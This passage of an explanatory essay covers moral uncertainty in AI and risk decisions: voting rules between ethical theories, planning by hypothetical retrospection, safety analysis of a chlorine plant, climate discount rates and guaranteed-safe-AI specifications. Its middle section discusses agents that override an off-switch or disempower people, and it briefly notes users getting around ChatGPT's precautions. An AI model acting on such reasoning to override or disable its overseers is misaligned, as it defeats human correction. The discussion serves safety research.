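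They tried two ways of combining the theories. In Nash voting, a sub-agent for each theory has a fixed budget of votes to use over a whole episode, and the system multiplies those votes by the credence in the theory. The sub-agents learn to vote strategically against one another. Their version of variance voting measures the spread of a theory's scores across all the situations the agent meets, which avoids the problem with rescaling separately for each decision.

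The tests were small grid-world versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit some people unless the agent intervenes. A utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while a deontological theory counts only people harmed by the agent's own action. In the simplest test, the agent could divert the trolley from X people towards one person. Under Nash voting, the theory with more credence always won, however large X was, because both sub-agents used their whole voting budgets. When the same budget had to cover two trolley problems in a row, the sub-agents saved some votes for the second, and the number of people began to matter. Variance voting responded to the stakes in every case.

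A second test added a compromise:

| | Push a large man in front of the trolley | Divert it towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological score | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Apart from minor glitches, Nash voting never diverted the trolley, since diverting it is not the best option under either theory. Variance voting diverted it when the credences in the two theories were fairly close. But variance voting failed a third test, in which the agent could also trigger a "doomsday" that scored −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. Adding this option, which is never the best under either theory, did not affect Nash voting, but it often changed variance voting's decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, much as adding Abandon changed the decision about the plant.

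Ecoffet and Lehman don't name a best rule, and they suspect that, because of impossibility results like Arrow's, designers can only choose which defects to accept. Nash voting was also often unstable in training. The experiments show that the philosophers' rules can control an agent over a series of steps, but the designers supplied every score and credence.

### Planning for hindsight

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) object in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* that it is hard to use voting to compare theories that give scores with theories that only permit or forbid. They instead use a procedure of Hansson's, in which the agent imagines looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes. Suppose you can either have an apple or toss a coin to win a holiday in Hawaii. You could defend tossing the coin even if you lost, because the chance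 was worth taking, but you couldn't defend passing up that chance for the apple.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to whole plans. An outcome is open to complaint under a theory if another plan could have led to a better outcome and also had better prospects beforehand. For each plan, the planner adds up the probabilities of outcomes open to complaint, counting complaints under different theories separately. It then picks the plan with the lowest total, called non-acceptability.

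The test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In a one-step version, Hal dies with probability 0.6 if he waits. If he steals, he and Carla, who may need the insulin herself, each die with probability 0.25. Hal has no complaint if he steals and dies anyway, because stealing gave him the better chance. Stealing therefore leaves only Carla with a possible complaint, with probability 0.25, while waiting leaves Hal with one with probability 0.6, so he should steal.

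In the full experiment, a delivery of insulin is 200 minutes away and Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in every ten minutes without any. Somebody may catch him on the way to Carla's house, and he can leave her money. The planner chose as follows:

| Theories and their ranking | Plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare first, then Hal's | Wait | 0 |
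| Hal's welfare first, then Carla's | Steal | 0 |
| Both equal, with an equal ban on stealing | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and a ban on uncompensated stealing first, then Carla's welfare | Steal and leave the larger payment | 0.147 |

The planner can therefore distinguish a choice that nobody could fault from a dilemma in which even the best plan is open to complaint. But the ban on stealing has surprisingly little effect, probably because Hal usually dies before he can steal anything and so rarely breaks it. In the one-step version he steals at once, so an equal ban would add a complaint to every outcome of stealing. Complaints would then total 1.25 for stealing and 0.6 for waiting, so Hal should wait. The ban therefore restrains him more when he is more likely to succeed in stealing, which is hard to justify to someone who thinks stealing is simply wrong.

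The method ranks theories instead of assigning them credences. When Carla's welfare ranks first, saving Hal cannot justify even the smallest risk to her. When theories rank equally, two near-copies of one theory count as two separate objections, a problem similar to the one caused by splitting Welfare into two versions. The problem had only 286 combinations of situation and time, and the planner solved it in under a tenth of a second. Kolker and colleagues expect the computation required to grow exponentially as problems get larger, so they recommend the method for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny.

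### Does certainty lead to taking control?

Eckersley thinks that uncertainty about values could also make powerful machines less dangerous. For almost any specific goal, other people may get in the way, so an agent that pursues the goal single-mindedly has a reason to take away their power to interfere. He offers two conjectures:

- *Totalitarian convergence*: powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives, under which more is always better, will try to disable or disempower others in all or almost all cases.
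- *Pluralistic non-convergence*: powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not do so, unless the others are a probable threat to a wide range of objectives.

He does not prove either. He argues partly by analogy with politics, where totalitarian movements have often claimed moral certainty.

The off-switch game supports a narrow version of the first conjecture, since a machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to override anyone who might err. But overriding one supervisor is much less than disempowering everybody, and the machine's behavior also depends on what its objective is. A machine whose top priority is obeying shutdown commands can be entirely certain of its objective and still not interfere with the switch. Eckersley allows for exceptions by saying "almost all" and excludes objectives finely tuned to preserve other agents, but he doesn't say how common the exceptions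 could be.

The second conjecture has less support. A machine that is only 60 per cent sure of the regulator's values will still bypass her if she errs 45 per cent of the time. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), an uncertain machine defers only if its uncertainty is well calibrated and it treats people's interventions as good evidence of what it should be doing. Eckersley's exception is also very wide. A machine can achieve almost no objective once it is switched off, so anyone who can switch it off may count as a threat to a wide range of objectives.

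The two conjectures can conflict. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that cannot learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average of the possible functions. Suppose that average is open-ended and always favours more of something. By the second conjecture, the agent should normally leave others alone because its objectives are uncertain. But it acts like an agent that is certain of the average, which by the first conjecture will almost always try to disempower others. Eckersley could avoid the conflict by restricting the second conjecture to agents that don't average, such as those that leave some pairs of options unranked. He would then need to show that their rule for choosing between unranked options doesn't also permit taking control.

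## How does uncertainty about values change the result of a safety analysis?

Before the regulator orders the refit, she asks her engineers how dangerous the plant would be afterwards. They can estimate how often people would die, but she also has to decide what rate of deaths is too high, and Welfare and Rights imply different limits. The engineers will also have made value judgements, for example about which harms to count.

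### What the engineers estimate

A safety analysis asks what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. Suppose the engineers find one way in which the refitted plant could kill people: a chlorine pipe bursts, and the valve that should shut off the gas fails to close. They expect a burst once in 500 years. If the valve fails one time in 1,000, whatever happened to the pipe, the yearly frequency of a fatal release is

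1/500 × 1/1,000 = 2 in a million

But a fire or a careless repair could damage the pipe and the valve together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is higher than one in a billion, because a single fire could destroy them all. The regulator's engineers therefore assign a probability of 0.3 to the hypothesis that the valve fails in one burst out of 40, which would make the frequency 50 in a million, and 0.7 to the original figure.

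Even someone who knew that the frequency was 2 in a million couldn't say whether a release would happen next year. Risk analysts call this chance variation aleatory uncertainty. The doubt about whether the frequency is 2 or 50 in a million is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge.

For one plant in one year, the two combine into a single probability of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 50 = 16.4 in a million. But if 10,000 plants of this design run for ten years, we should expect about 0.2 fatal releases at a frequency of 2 in a million and 5 at a frequency of 50 in a million. The weighted average, 1.64, describes neither case well.

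The engineers can reduce their lack of knowledge through research, but they would have to test the valve, not just watch the plant run. Forty years without a release would lower the probability of the higher frequency only from 0.3 to 0.2996.

### What counts as harm, and how to add it up

By counting fatal releases, the engineers have left out injuries and evacuations, and they treat a release that kills one person like a release that kills fifty. Suppose they compare two designs for the refit:

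| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Who would die in a release | one neighbour, who lives by the fence | fifty villagers |
| Yearly frequency of a fatal release | 8 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths in a million years | 8 | 50 |
| Yearly risk to the most exposed person | 8 in a million | 1 in a million |

Design A is safer by expected deaths, and design B is safer by the other two measures. An engineer who reports only one measure largely decides which design the regulator will choose.

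An influential 1975 study of reactor safety introduced the definition of risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, which is now standard in many technical fields. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that this definition leaves out too much. In his example, gas is leaking in the machine room of a chemical factory, and only one repairman can stop it. If he goes in, he has a 0.9 chance of dying in an explosion. Otherwise the gas must be released outside, where it would expose 10,000 people to a 0.001 chance of death each. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 10, so the standard measure favours sending him in. Many people would do so, but Hansson thinks a rational person may refuse, because sending him would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

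The best defence of the usual measure, expected deaths, is that minimising it saves the most lives over many decisions. If a region expects 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, about 100 more people will die each year without them. This reasoning fails for a single rare event. A 0.001 chance of killing fifty people has fewer expected deaths than a 0.1 chance of killing one, but nobody can know beforehand which will kill fewer. One can group such decisions under a common policy, and Hansson accepts this for car safety rules. But the result can then depend on the grouping, such as whether protecting workers from radiation counts as radiation policy or workplace policy, and no grouping is large enough to average out a nuclear war.

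The usual measure also ignores who bears the risk. Hansson describes a polluting factory that benefits Sweden as a whole, while its neighbours bear all the health risk and get much less of the money. Supporters of Rights make the same complaint about the chlorine plant. The engineers could include unfairness in the severity score, but then they could no longer measure severity by counting deaths.

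Johansen and Rausand (2014), in *Ambiguity in Risk Assessment*, offer a checklist for finding such choices. It includes averaging risks over a population, converting harms into money and discounting future harms. They also distinguish value conflicts from other reasons why people read an analysis differently:

- Linguistic ambiguity: a statement has more than one meaning. A "fatal release" might be one that kills somebody or one that could.
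- Contextual ambiguity: analysts can reasonably frame the problem in different ways. They might or might not include the lorries that take chlorine to the waterworks.
- Normative ambiguity: people apply conflicting values. One may care about the average risk in the village and another about the family nearest the fence.

Clearer wording can reduce linguistic ambiguity. Different framings may be worth keeping if everyone knows which assumptions each result depends on. When values conflict, Johansen and Rausand advise analysts to state the value judgements openly and, if serious conflict remains, to use the analysis as a basis for discussing preferences and trade-offs. They admit their procedure is coarse.

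Their definition of normative ambiguity deliberately excludes whether a risk is tolerable given everything else people want, although their checklist includes the criteria for accepting a risk. This omission matters at the plant because supporters of Welfare and supporters of Rights could agree on every word and number in the engineers' report and still disagree about which risks to tolerate.

### Where a tolerance comes from

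Suppose the highest tolerable yearly frequency of a release is 100 in a million under Welfare and 10 in a million under Rights. According to Hansson, the most common proposed limits for lethal risks are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. He stresses that the fact that people accept these levels does not make them acceptable. We also can't apply them directly to the plant, because they concern a person's lifetime risk. At a yearly frequency of 10 in a million, the chance of a release during a neighbour's 70 years is about 1 in 1,400, though a release would not necessarily kill that neighbour.

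A supporter of Welfare can derive a tolerance by comparing the plant's benefits with the deaths it is likely to cause. Deriving one from Rights is harder. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm can be and still violate somebody's rights. If any probability were enough, nobody could drive through a town. A limit of 10 in a million would avoid this, but Nozick pointed out that the rights tradition sets no minimum size for harms that are certain, so that even stealing a pin violates its owner's rights.

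Hansson replies that a small chance of a great harm need not count the same as a small harm, but he agrees that a theory of rights does not determine the limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggests that everyone has a right not to have risks imposed on them, but that others may override this right as part of a fair exchange. For example, I may expose you to the danger of my driving because you may expose me to yours. If this is right, the tolerance under Rights depends on what the neighbours get from the plant, perhaps including the free clinic, and 10 in a million is only a placeholder.

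### How much evidence is enough

Suppose the engineers must state in their report whether the valve fails independently of the pipe, without giving probabilities. Either answer could be wrong, and philosophers call the chance of such an error inductive risk. Evidence rarely rules out error completely, so somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough. The argument from inductive risk holds that this decision should depend on how bad each error would be. If an aircraft engine may have a serious defect, delaying the flight unnecessarily is better than taking off with a faulty engine. Scientists, by contrast, usually worry more about announcing an effect that doesn't exist than about missing a real one.

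A mistake about the valve is worse under the Rights value system than under Welfare. Under Welfare, the plant is acceptable whether its risk is 2 or 50 in a million, so the mistake would not change the decision. Under Rights, wrongly assuming that the valve is independent would lead the regulator to approve a plant with five times the permitted risk. An engineer who takes Rights seriously should therefore want better evidence before writing that the valve is independent.

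Critics reply that engineers don't have to accept either hypothesis. On a view associated with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, engineers should report the probability of 0.7 and leave the decision to the regulator. Similarly, under the European Food Safety Authority's 2016 draft guidance, risk assessors describe the uncertainty, and decision-makers weigh it against other considerations. Sahlin and Troffaes defend this guidance in *A note on EFSA's ongoing efforts to increase transparency of uncertainty*.

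This reply works for the valve, but the 0.7 figure depends on many other assumptions, such as the accuracy of the instruments that measured the corrosion. Hansson argues that people cannot keep a probability for everything they believe, so they have to treat many things as certain for the time being, and that how readily they should do so depends on the stakes. He imagines checking a revolver and concluding that he knows it is empty, but he can still reasonably say no if somebody points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger. Sahlin and Troffaes also think that some subjective judgement is unavoidable, and they want assessors to admit it. So reporting probabilities makes the most important judgements visible, but it doesn't remove values from the analysis.

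Hansson proposes different standards of proof for different purposes. Scientists should keep strict standards for what goes into textbooks, while policymakers may act on weaker evidence. The precautionary principle in international law, for example, lets governments act against a danger that scientists have good reason to suspect but have not yet proved. Hansson concedes that this approach could not be applied consistently, since relaxing the standard for toxicology would mean reconsidering the basic biology behind it.

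Waiting for proof can mean missing large harms. Hansson estimates that epidemiological studies reliably detect an increase in a disease only if the relative increase is about 10 per cent or more. If a disease affects one person in ten, a chemical could therefore cause it in one more person out of every hundred without researchers detecting it. That is 1,000 times the common limit of 1 in 100,000, so a study that finds no harm is poor evidence that the harm is below the limit.

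The regulator must also decide how to compare an uncertain frequency with a limit. The most likely frequency, 2 in a million, is within the tolerance under Rights, but the average, 16.4 in a million, is not. The plant would also fail if she required 95 per cent confidence that the frequency is below 10. She might know which moral theory is right and still not know which test to use. In *Severe Uncertainty in Science, Medicine, and Technology*, Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi (2022) use "normative uncertainty" to cover doubt about the correct theory of rational choice as well as moral uncertainty.

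### What a single probability hides

The refit is acceptable with probability 1 under Welfare, because both possible frequencies are below 100 in a million. Under Rights it is acceptable only if the frequency is 2, which has a probability of 0.7. Weighting by credence gives

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88

Very different situations could produce this number, even though it looks like an ordinary estimate of reliability. The regulator might be certain of Rights while her engineers are 88 per cent sure that the frequency is below 10 in a million. She should then consider paying for more tests. Or the engineers might be certain that the frequency is 50 in a million while she has a credence of 0.88 in Welfare. More tests would then waste money.

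She is uncertain about both the frequency and values. If tests show that the frequency is 2, the figure rises to 1.0, and her doubt about values no longer affects whether the refit is acceptable. If they show that it is 50, the figure falls to 0.6, and all the remaining doubt is about values. No test changes her credences in Welfare and Rights, though other facts, such as whether the neighbours agreed to the danger, could affect what Rights requires.

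The figure also changes if she is unsure what tolerance Rights sets. Suppose she divides her credence in Rights equally between a version with a tolerance of 10 in a million and a stricter one with a tolerance of 1. The refit fails the stricter version at both possible frequencies, so the total falls to 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.74. Averaging the two original tolerances would be worse. It gives a limit of 64 in a million, which is above both frequencies, so the refit would appear certain to be acceptable and the objection from Rights would disappear.

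Instead of one blended number, the engineers could give her a separate result for each value system. They could also report the range of weights over which a decision holds. If w is the weight of Welfare, the refit is acceptable with probability 0.7 + 0.3w before the tests. Suppose she will approve it only if this is at least 0.8:

| | Before testing | Tests show 2 in a million | Tests show 50 in a million |
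|---|---|---|---|
| Blended number | 0.88 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Welfare / Rights | 1 / 0.7 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Weights of Welfare that allow approval | 1/3 or more | any | 0.8 or more |

The separate results are the most useful for a reader who doesn't share the regulator's credences, because she can apply her own to them, and she can't recover those results from 0.88 alone. The range shows how much people can disagree about the weights and still reach the same decision. Before testing, even someone who gave Welfare a weight of 0.4 would approve the refit. But the range depends on the required probability. If that were 0.9 instead of 0.8, Welfare would need a weight of at least 2/3, so the regulator's 0.6 would no longer be enough.

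The blended number is still useful to a regulator who has to decide and trusts her credences. With dozens of value systems, separate results would also be hard to read, and an official could pick whichever result suited her. But engineers have no special authority over the credences, so they should at least report the separate results alongside any blended number. All these figures reflect only whether the refit passes a limit, not by how much, so frequencies of 11 and 11,000 in a million both count as failures under Rights.

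### The price of a loss in a hundred years

In climate policy, one disputed number can decide the result. Cutting emissions costs money now and prevents losses much later, so economists convert future losses into present value with a discount rate r:

present value = loss / (1 + r)^years

The economist Nicholas Stern used a central rate of 1.4 per cent in his review of climate change, while William Nordhaus used a long-term rate of 4.5 per cent. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, take these two positions as the ends of the public debate. For a loss of one million in 100 years, they give:

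- at 1.4 per cent: 1,000,000 / 1.014^100, or about 249,000
- at 4.5 per cent: 1,000,000 / 1.045^100, or about 12,300

Preventing the same future loss is worth about twenty times as much today at Stern's discount rate as at Nordhaus's. So Stern recommended fast, deep cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus recommended slower, more modest ones.

Economists often build the discount rate from the Ramsey rule, r = δ + ηg. The growth rate of consumption, g, is a matter of fact, though a very uncertain one. The other two inputs are value judgements. δ is how much less we count welfare for each year it lies in the future, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* reports that the British government uses 0.5 per cent for δ, 1 for η and 2 per cent for g, then adds 1 per cent for the risk of catastrophe, which gives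 a total of 3.5 per cent. For very long projects, officials also repeat the calculation with δ at zero, which shows how much the result depends on that value judgement.

Economists disagree about whether the discount rate is a value judgement, as well as about what it should be. Stern argued for his rate mainly on ethical grounds, while Nordhaus based his on the returns that people actually get on investments.

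Drupp and colleagues surveyed more than 200 experts, who recommended rates from 0 to 10 per cent, with a median of 2 per cent. More than three quarters found 2 per cent acceptable. For δ alone, the most common answer was zero, but the mean was 1.1 per cent.

Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put the same questions to philosophers. Only 11 of them recommended a rate. Their mean, about 2.27 per cent, was almost identical to the economists', although the two groups disagreed about the values behind it. The philosophers tended to choose a lower δ because they cared more about treating generations equally, but their median η was higher, which raises the rate when people expect growth.

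Nesje and colleagues also found that the method of combining the philosophers' answers could nearly double the estimated harm from carbon emissions. The philosophers' median δ was 0.075 per cent and their median η was 1.25, a combination that none of them held. Using these medians, a standard climate model estimated that emitting a ton of carbon dioxide in 2020 did $219 of harm. When the researchers instead ran the model on each philosopher's own answers and took the median result, the estimate was $112.

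The economist Martin Weitzman proposed blending the discount rates of more than 2,000 economists. Stern's and Nordhaus's rates are enough to show the effect. If we average their present values with equal weight, the loss in 100 years is worth about 131,000 today, which is equivalent to using a single rate of 2.1 per cent. For a loss one year away, the equivalent rate is about 2.9 per cent. The blended rate falls over time because distant losses almost vanish at the higher rate, so the lower rate determines most of the average. If we average the two rates instead, we get 2.95 per cent and a present value of only 55,000.

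How far the blended rate falls depends on how widely the opinions are spread. *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) reports an argument by the economists Mark Freeman and Ben Groom that the right spread to use depends on whether the experts disagree about facts or values. If the experts are all estimating the same fact, their errors partly cancel out, so we should use the uncertainty of their average. With 200 independent experts, that is about a fourteenth of the spread of their individual answers. If they hold different values, there are no errors to cancel, so we should use the whole spread. The same survey answers can therefore justify different policies, depending on whether we think the experts were estimating a fact or expressing their values.

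Governments also change their discount rates. In 2023, the United States replaced its rates of 7 and 3 per cent for analysing regulations with a single rate of 2 per cent, as the research network EDGI reports in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. In February 2025, the new administration restored the old guidance, following an executive order on deregulation. A loss of one million in 100 years has a present value of about 138,000 at 2 per cent, 52,000 at 3 per cent and 1,150 at 7 per cent.

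DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, argue against using any single rate to represent disagreement about the discount rate. They combine seven rates, from 1 to 7 per cent, with six climate models. For each of the 42 combinations, they calculate a policy's regret, which is how much more it costs than the best policy would if that combination were correct. They then choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret. This policy is similar to the one that would be chosen at a rate of 2 per cent, and it keeps warming below 2°C under most assumptions about costs and damages.

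This method doesn't require a credence for each rate, but it still faces the problem of a common scale because it compares regrets calculated at different rates. A given future loss counts for more at 1 per cent than at 7 per cent, so the lower rates tend to produce the largest regrets and have the most influence on the choice. Someone who favours a high rate could fairly ask why the two sets of regrets should be comparable.

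### Treating moral uncertainty as model risk

Engineers and climate scientists know how to work with several models that disagree. Zanetti, the philosopher who wrote the LSE post on moral uncertainty, suggests handling some moral uncertainty the same way, as model risk, the danger of relying on a wrong model. He treats the rules for comparing value systems, such as Lockhart's rule of equal ranges and variance voting, as models. A person who doesn't know which rule to use should apply several and choose an option that does reasonably well under all of them.

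MacAskill and colleagues argued that we should treat moral and factual uncertainty alike. Zanetti objects that risk analysts already treat different kinds of factual uncertainty differently. A person could accept ordinary gambles at their average value and still be very cautious about relying on one doubtful model. She would have a reason to avoid an option whose high score depends on one exchange rate between value systems.

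This is sensible advice for the regulator, but "stable across models" needs a careful definition. As with averaging over exchange rates, the result can depend on which system's scores she keeps fixed. Run looks perfectly stable if she fixes the Welfare scores, and Close does if she fixes the Rights scores. She can avoid this problem by comparing the options' ranks instead of their scores. Retrofit never ranks last, whatever the exchange rate, while Run and Close each rank last at some rates.

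The comparison with scientific models is also limited, because measurements may eventually show that one climate model predicts better than another but can't show that variance voting is better than equal ranges. If the value systems share no scale, none of the models can be correct, and Zanetti accepts that a common scale would then be a distortion. The regulator must also decide which models are reasonable enough to include, and that choice could determine the result.

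The proposal is least convincing for value systems with extreme stakes. Zanetti would let a cautious person discard an option that wins only because an unlikely theory gives it an enormous score, since such a win depends heavily on the exchange rate. The regulator could then set aside the case for closing the plant that rests on Posterity, the system on which any chlorine plant is a monstrous wrong. But her doubt about the exchange rate is not evidence that Posterity is false. If one of the engineers' models gave ten deaths from a burst pipe and another gave ten thousand, she would not let them leave the burst pipe out of the analysis.

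## Can a safety guarantee allow for disagreement about what counts as harm?

The regulator can read one result for Welfare and another for Rights, then decide for herself. If a machine adjusts the plant every few seconds, she can't do this for each adjustment, so somebody has to specify in advance which effects count as harm and how much risk of harm the machine may take.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of designs for such machines. They argue that testing alone cannot show that a dangerous system is safe. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, and users got around its precautions within a day of its release. A guaranteed safe system would instead come with a proof or a numerical bound, which depends on three components:

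- a world model, which describes mathematically how the machine's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which checks that the machine meets the specification if the world model is right

At the plant, the world model would cover pressure, valves and weather. The specification might limit the yearly probability of a fatal gas release to 10 in a million, and the verifier would reject any control program unless it could prove that the program kept the risk within this limit.

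### A bound relative to a definition

The proposal deals with uncertainty mostly in the world model. The model should handle both Bayesian uncertainty, where every hypothesis has a probability, and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can assign one. For example, because people are hard to predict, the model can list many ways a person might behave, and the verifier must check that the limit holds for all of them. Doubt about the model also weakens the guarantee by a calculable amount. If the model is wrong with probability at most 0.001 at each step, a proof that covers 100 steps holds in the real world with probability at least 0.999^100, or about 0.90.

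Dalrymple and colleagues say less about uncertainty about the specification. They allow for a set of specifications or a probability distribution over them, and they admit that "harm" is vague. But in their formal definition, only the world model returns a set of possibilities. The specification is a single function that scores each combination of control program and world model between 0 and 1.

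Any bound on harm holds only relative to the function that specifies what counts as harm. If that function counts only deaths from gas, the verifier can prove that closing a chlorine plant is harmless, even if the waterworks then runs out of chlorine and villagers die from untreated water.

Even a careful definition of harm contains value judgements. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, as a starting point, that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better one. Suppose a villager's situation scores 0.8 while the plant runs and 0.6 after it closes. If the default is the clean water she is used to, at 0.8, closing the plant harms her. If the default is the life she would have had without the plant, say 0.5, closing it takes away a benefit but doesn't harm her. The definition doesn't specify the default, so whoever builds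 the model has to choose it.

A written specification at least lets outsiders see such choices. The villagers could find the clause that leaves out untreated water and object to it, which would be much harder if the judgement were hidden in a neural network's training data. Dalrymple and colleagues want the public to decide acceptable levels of risk by collective deliberation, but they don't say what to do if people still disagree afterwards.

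### Where the Safeguarded AI programme stands

ARIA, a British agency that funds research, is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. The original plan, from early 2024, was to build "gatekeepers" that check other AI systems against a specification, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only with these checks in place.

In late 2025 the agency cancelled the programme's machine-learning strand. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon. Under the programme's second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the £18 million saved goes into open-source tools that let AI agents write and check proofs on a large scale. Ammann, who now directs the programme, thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers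 has become less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA's call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* (2024) offered £3.4 million for social research, including ways to bargain over "irreconcilable differences" in goals and risk tolerances. ARIA funds six teams, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page on this research. Markus Brill leads one on aggregating people's safety preferences, and Aviv Ovadya leads one on deliberating about specifications. The others work on AI that follows the law, formal models of society, the governance of AI research organisations, and ways to verify safety without revealing private information.

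Ammann hopes for specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". Cybersecurity will be an easy test of this, because almost everyone agrees that a firewall should keep intruders out. Her list of possible later applications includes hospital triage and vaccine supply, where people disagree about whom to protect first.

### Requiring a bound under every specification

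The most cautious way to admit several specifications is to require the machine to meet all of them. Suppose the machine decides how much chlorine to store at the plant. A large store could leak, but a small one might leave the waterworks short. The Welfare specification counts every death and allows a yearly probability of 100 in a million. The Rights specification counts only deaths from gas, because the neighbours never accepted that danger, and allows 10 in a million. These are invented yearly probabilities of at least one death, per million:

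| Store | From gas | From untreated water | Harm under Welfare (limit 100) | Harm under Rights (limit 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Small | 20 | 150 | 170 | 20 |
| None | 0 | 900 | 900 | 0 |

The large store meets only the Welfare specification, having no store meets only the Rights specification, and the small store meets neither. No option meets both, so the machine has no permitted action, even though each specification is reasonable on its own. Doing nothing doesn't avoid the problem, because it leaves the plant with whatever chlorine is already in its tanks.

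Choosing at random can sometimes satisfy everyone when no single option does. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) gives an example with three options and three stakeholders, each of whom has a minimum standard. Every option fails at least one stakeholder's standard, but a lottery that picks the options with probabilities of 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15 meets all three standards. Similarly, a company could send 90 per cent of requests to a capable but risky model and the rest to a safer one. No lottery works at the plant, because the Rights limit allows the large store at most a fifth of the time, and the machine would then exceed the Welfare limit several times over.

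Choo and colleagues point out that knowing no solution exists is useful, because people can then stop searching for a compromise and look for new options. If the waterworks found a second supplier, the plant could keep a very small store, with a risk of 8 in a million from gas and 30 in a million from untreated water. That would meet both specifications.

But new options won't always turn up, and adding a specification can only shrink the set of permitted actions. If the regulator included Posterity, which rules out any chlorine plant, the machine would have to close the plant or break a rule. When the machine must satisfy every specification, even one that is unlikely to be right can block an action.

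### Weighting the specifications

Weighting specifications by credence removes the veto. Since the limits differ, the machine could express each probability of harm as a multiple of that specification's own limit, and allow an action if the weighted average is at most 1. Suppose the regulator's credence in Rights is only 0.1. For the large store, the probability of harm is half the Welfare limit and five times the Rights limit:

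0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.95

The machine may keep the large store even though the risk to the neighbours is five times the Rights limit, which the single number 0.95 does not show. In general, if a specification has credence c and there is no harm under the others, the machine can exceed that specification's limit by a factor of up to 1/c. A rule that only requires specifications with a total credence of 0.9 to be satisfied is worse. Rights would have no effect, and the machine could impose any risk from gas up to the Welfare limit of 100 in a million, ten times the Rights limit.

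This matters more when the weights are shares of the population, because the tenth of the villagers who favour Rights may be those who live by the fence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls disagreement about how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", but suggests that voting and similar methods could manage it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) recommends median-based methods for choosing a numerical limit. If three people propose limits of 1, 10 and 100 in a million, the median is 10, and the person who proposed 1 can't lower it by demanding zero. But Welfare and Rights differ on both what to count and the limit, and according to the paper, there is no known work on choosing the two together.

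Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, look for a middle way between vetoes and majorities. Brill is one of the authors. They object that approval thresholds count how many people reject an option, but can't distinguish scattered, mild disapproval from a united minority's strong objection. They therefore give each group a veto in proportion to its size. A group can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and all of them prefer a large enough share of the other options:

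share of options that every member prefers > 1 − the group's share of the population

With ten options, a united group of 35 per cent could block the three it likes least, whatever everyone else wanted. In another version, an option is harder to block the more people approve of it.

This protection leaves a gap when used as a safety limit. If eight of the ten options would endanger the people by the fence, they can still block only three. An owner could use up those people's veto by submitting several near-copies of the worst plan, much as a second refit plan changed the Borda count. Dong and colleagues treat the remaining options as a list of acceptable ones from which somebody chooses later, so a dangerous option could still be chosen.

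### Ruling out only catastrophes

In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple proposes a specification that describes only the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. The machine does not try to pursue "value" at all. Nearly all value systems condemn human extinction, so people can agree on this specification even if they disagree about almost everything else. He thinks this would give them time to work on the harder problem of what they value.

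The approach avoids most of the disagreement by leaving disputed questions unanswered. Suppose a catastrophe at the plant is defined as a release that kills a thousand people, and all three stores keep its probability below the agreed limit. The machine may then use any of them, and the regulator still has to choose between the neighbours' safety and the water supply. Leaving that choice to her is reasonable if she has time to make it. The approach doesn't protect against lesser harms.

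People may also disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. A commenter on Dalrymple's list gave the example of AI-generated persuasion that leaves everyone effectively insane. The commenter argued that recognising such a case requires knowing which arguments mislead people about what is right, and that this seems to require a full account of human values. Dalrymple replied that the powerful system would only have to argue that its plan meets the specification. People would settle the questions about values beforehand, with the help of weaker AI systems. The specification would also penalise plans that push the world away from what would have happened without powerful AI. These measures might keep the system from persuading people, but somebody would still have to decide which changes in people's beliefs count as damage.

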